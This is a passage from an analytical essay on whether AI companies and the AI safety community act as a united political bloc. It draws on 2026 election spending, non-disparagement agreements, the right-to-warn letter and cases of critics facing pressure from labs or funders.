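The strongest evidence against a united AI elite is that people and companies in the industry funded opposing groups in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

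The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety. A political committee linked to Public First Action supported him. The interlocked companies Murray studied almost never backed opposing sides in the same race.

The spending doesn't refute the class-cohesion thesis. OpenAI and Anthropic share no directors, so the thesis gives no particular reason to expect them to agree, and Brockman's donations were personal. But the spending does count against the popular idea that people from effective altruism and the early days of OpenAI run the industry as a single bloc. Brockman worked with most of Anthropic's founders for years, which should create at least as much cohesion as a few board meetings. The two labs better fit the pluralists'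 view that companies agree on some things and compete on the rest.

Public quarrels between Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker evidence of whether the companies are politically united than their donations are. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots, just as OpenAI was preparing to introduce them, and Altman called the commercials dishonest. But Coca-Cola and Pepsi have attacked each other's drinks for decades while belonging to the same lobbying association.

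People within AI safety also criticize the labs openly. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, Zach Stein-Perlman published a post on LessWrong called *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic has many friends on that forum, where readers care a great deal about whether the trust has power.

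### What dissent has cost

Several people have been penalized, or expected to be, for criticizing a lab. The best-documented case is OpenAI's exit agreement. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement promises, and it released the people who had signed them.

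These agreements don't depend on anyone's memory of being snubbed, and they applied to difficult and easy colleagues alike. They probably also hid some criticism, so outsiders who judged the field's unity by former employees' public statements before 2024 would have overestimated it.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity shows that they feared retaliation, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have retaliated.

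The evidence on jobs and board seats is harder to interpret. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it cited a document he had shared with outside researchers as its main reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Altman complained to her about it and, according to news reports, tried to get her off the board. She lost her seat after voting to dismiss him, so the paper wasn't the immediate reason.

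In all these cases the pressure came from the organization that the person had criticized. Westphal and Khanna found a more powerful kind of pressure, punishment by people at other organizations. In AI safety, criticizing a lab often seems to open up opportunities elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, Kokotajlo started a research group whose forecasts drew a large audience, and Toner went on to lead CSET. All three are prominent, and a less well-known critic might struggle to find work without anyone hearing about it. Still, a critic of one lab can find employers and friends among its rivals and skeptics, so no single group can shut them out.

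It may be riskier to criticize the community itself, or the people who fund it. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of how scholars study existential risk. They wrote that senior figures had urged them not to publish it, partly for fear that funders would object, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Their experience is close to what Westphal and Khanna described, though it involved no shared directors. But this is their own account of a bitter argument, and they didn't identify any grant refused because of the paper.

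Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, lost its largest funder. Its head, Oliver Habryka, had often criticized Open Philanthropy in public. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, withdrew from several kinds of work, including Lightcone's. Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, attributed the withdrawals to his limited time and energy and to the risk that controversial grantees posed to his reputation. Good Ventures dropped other groups too, which makes retaliation against one critic less likely. But a funder that avoids controversy will tend to avoid outspoken people, even if it doesn't mean to punish them.

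Open Philanthropy published most of its grants, so researchers could check whether people who criticized it under their own names later received less money than colleagues with similar records who hadn't. They would also need the rejected applications, which funders rarely release, because they couldn't tell from the public data whether the funder had turned a critic down or the critic had stopped applying.
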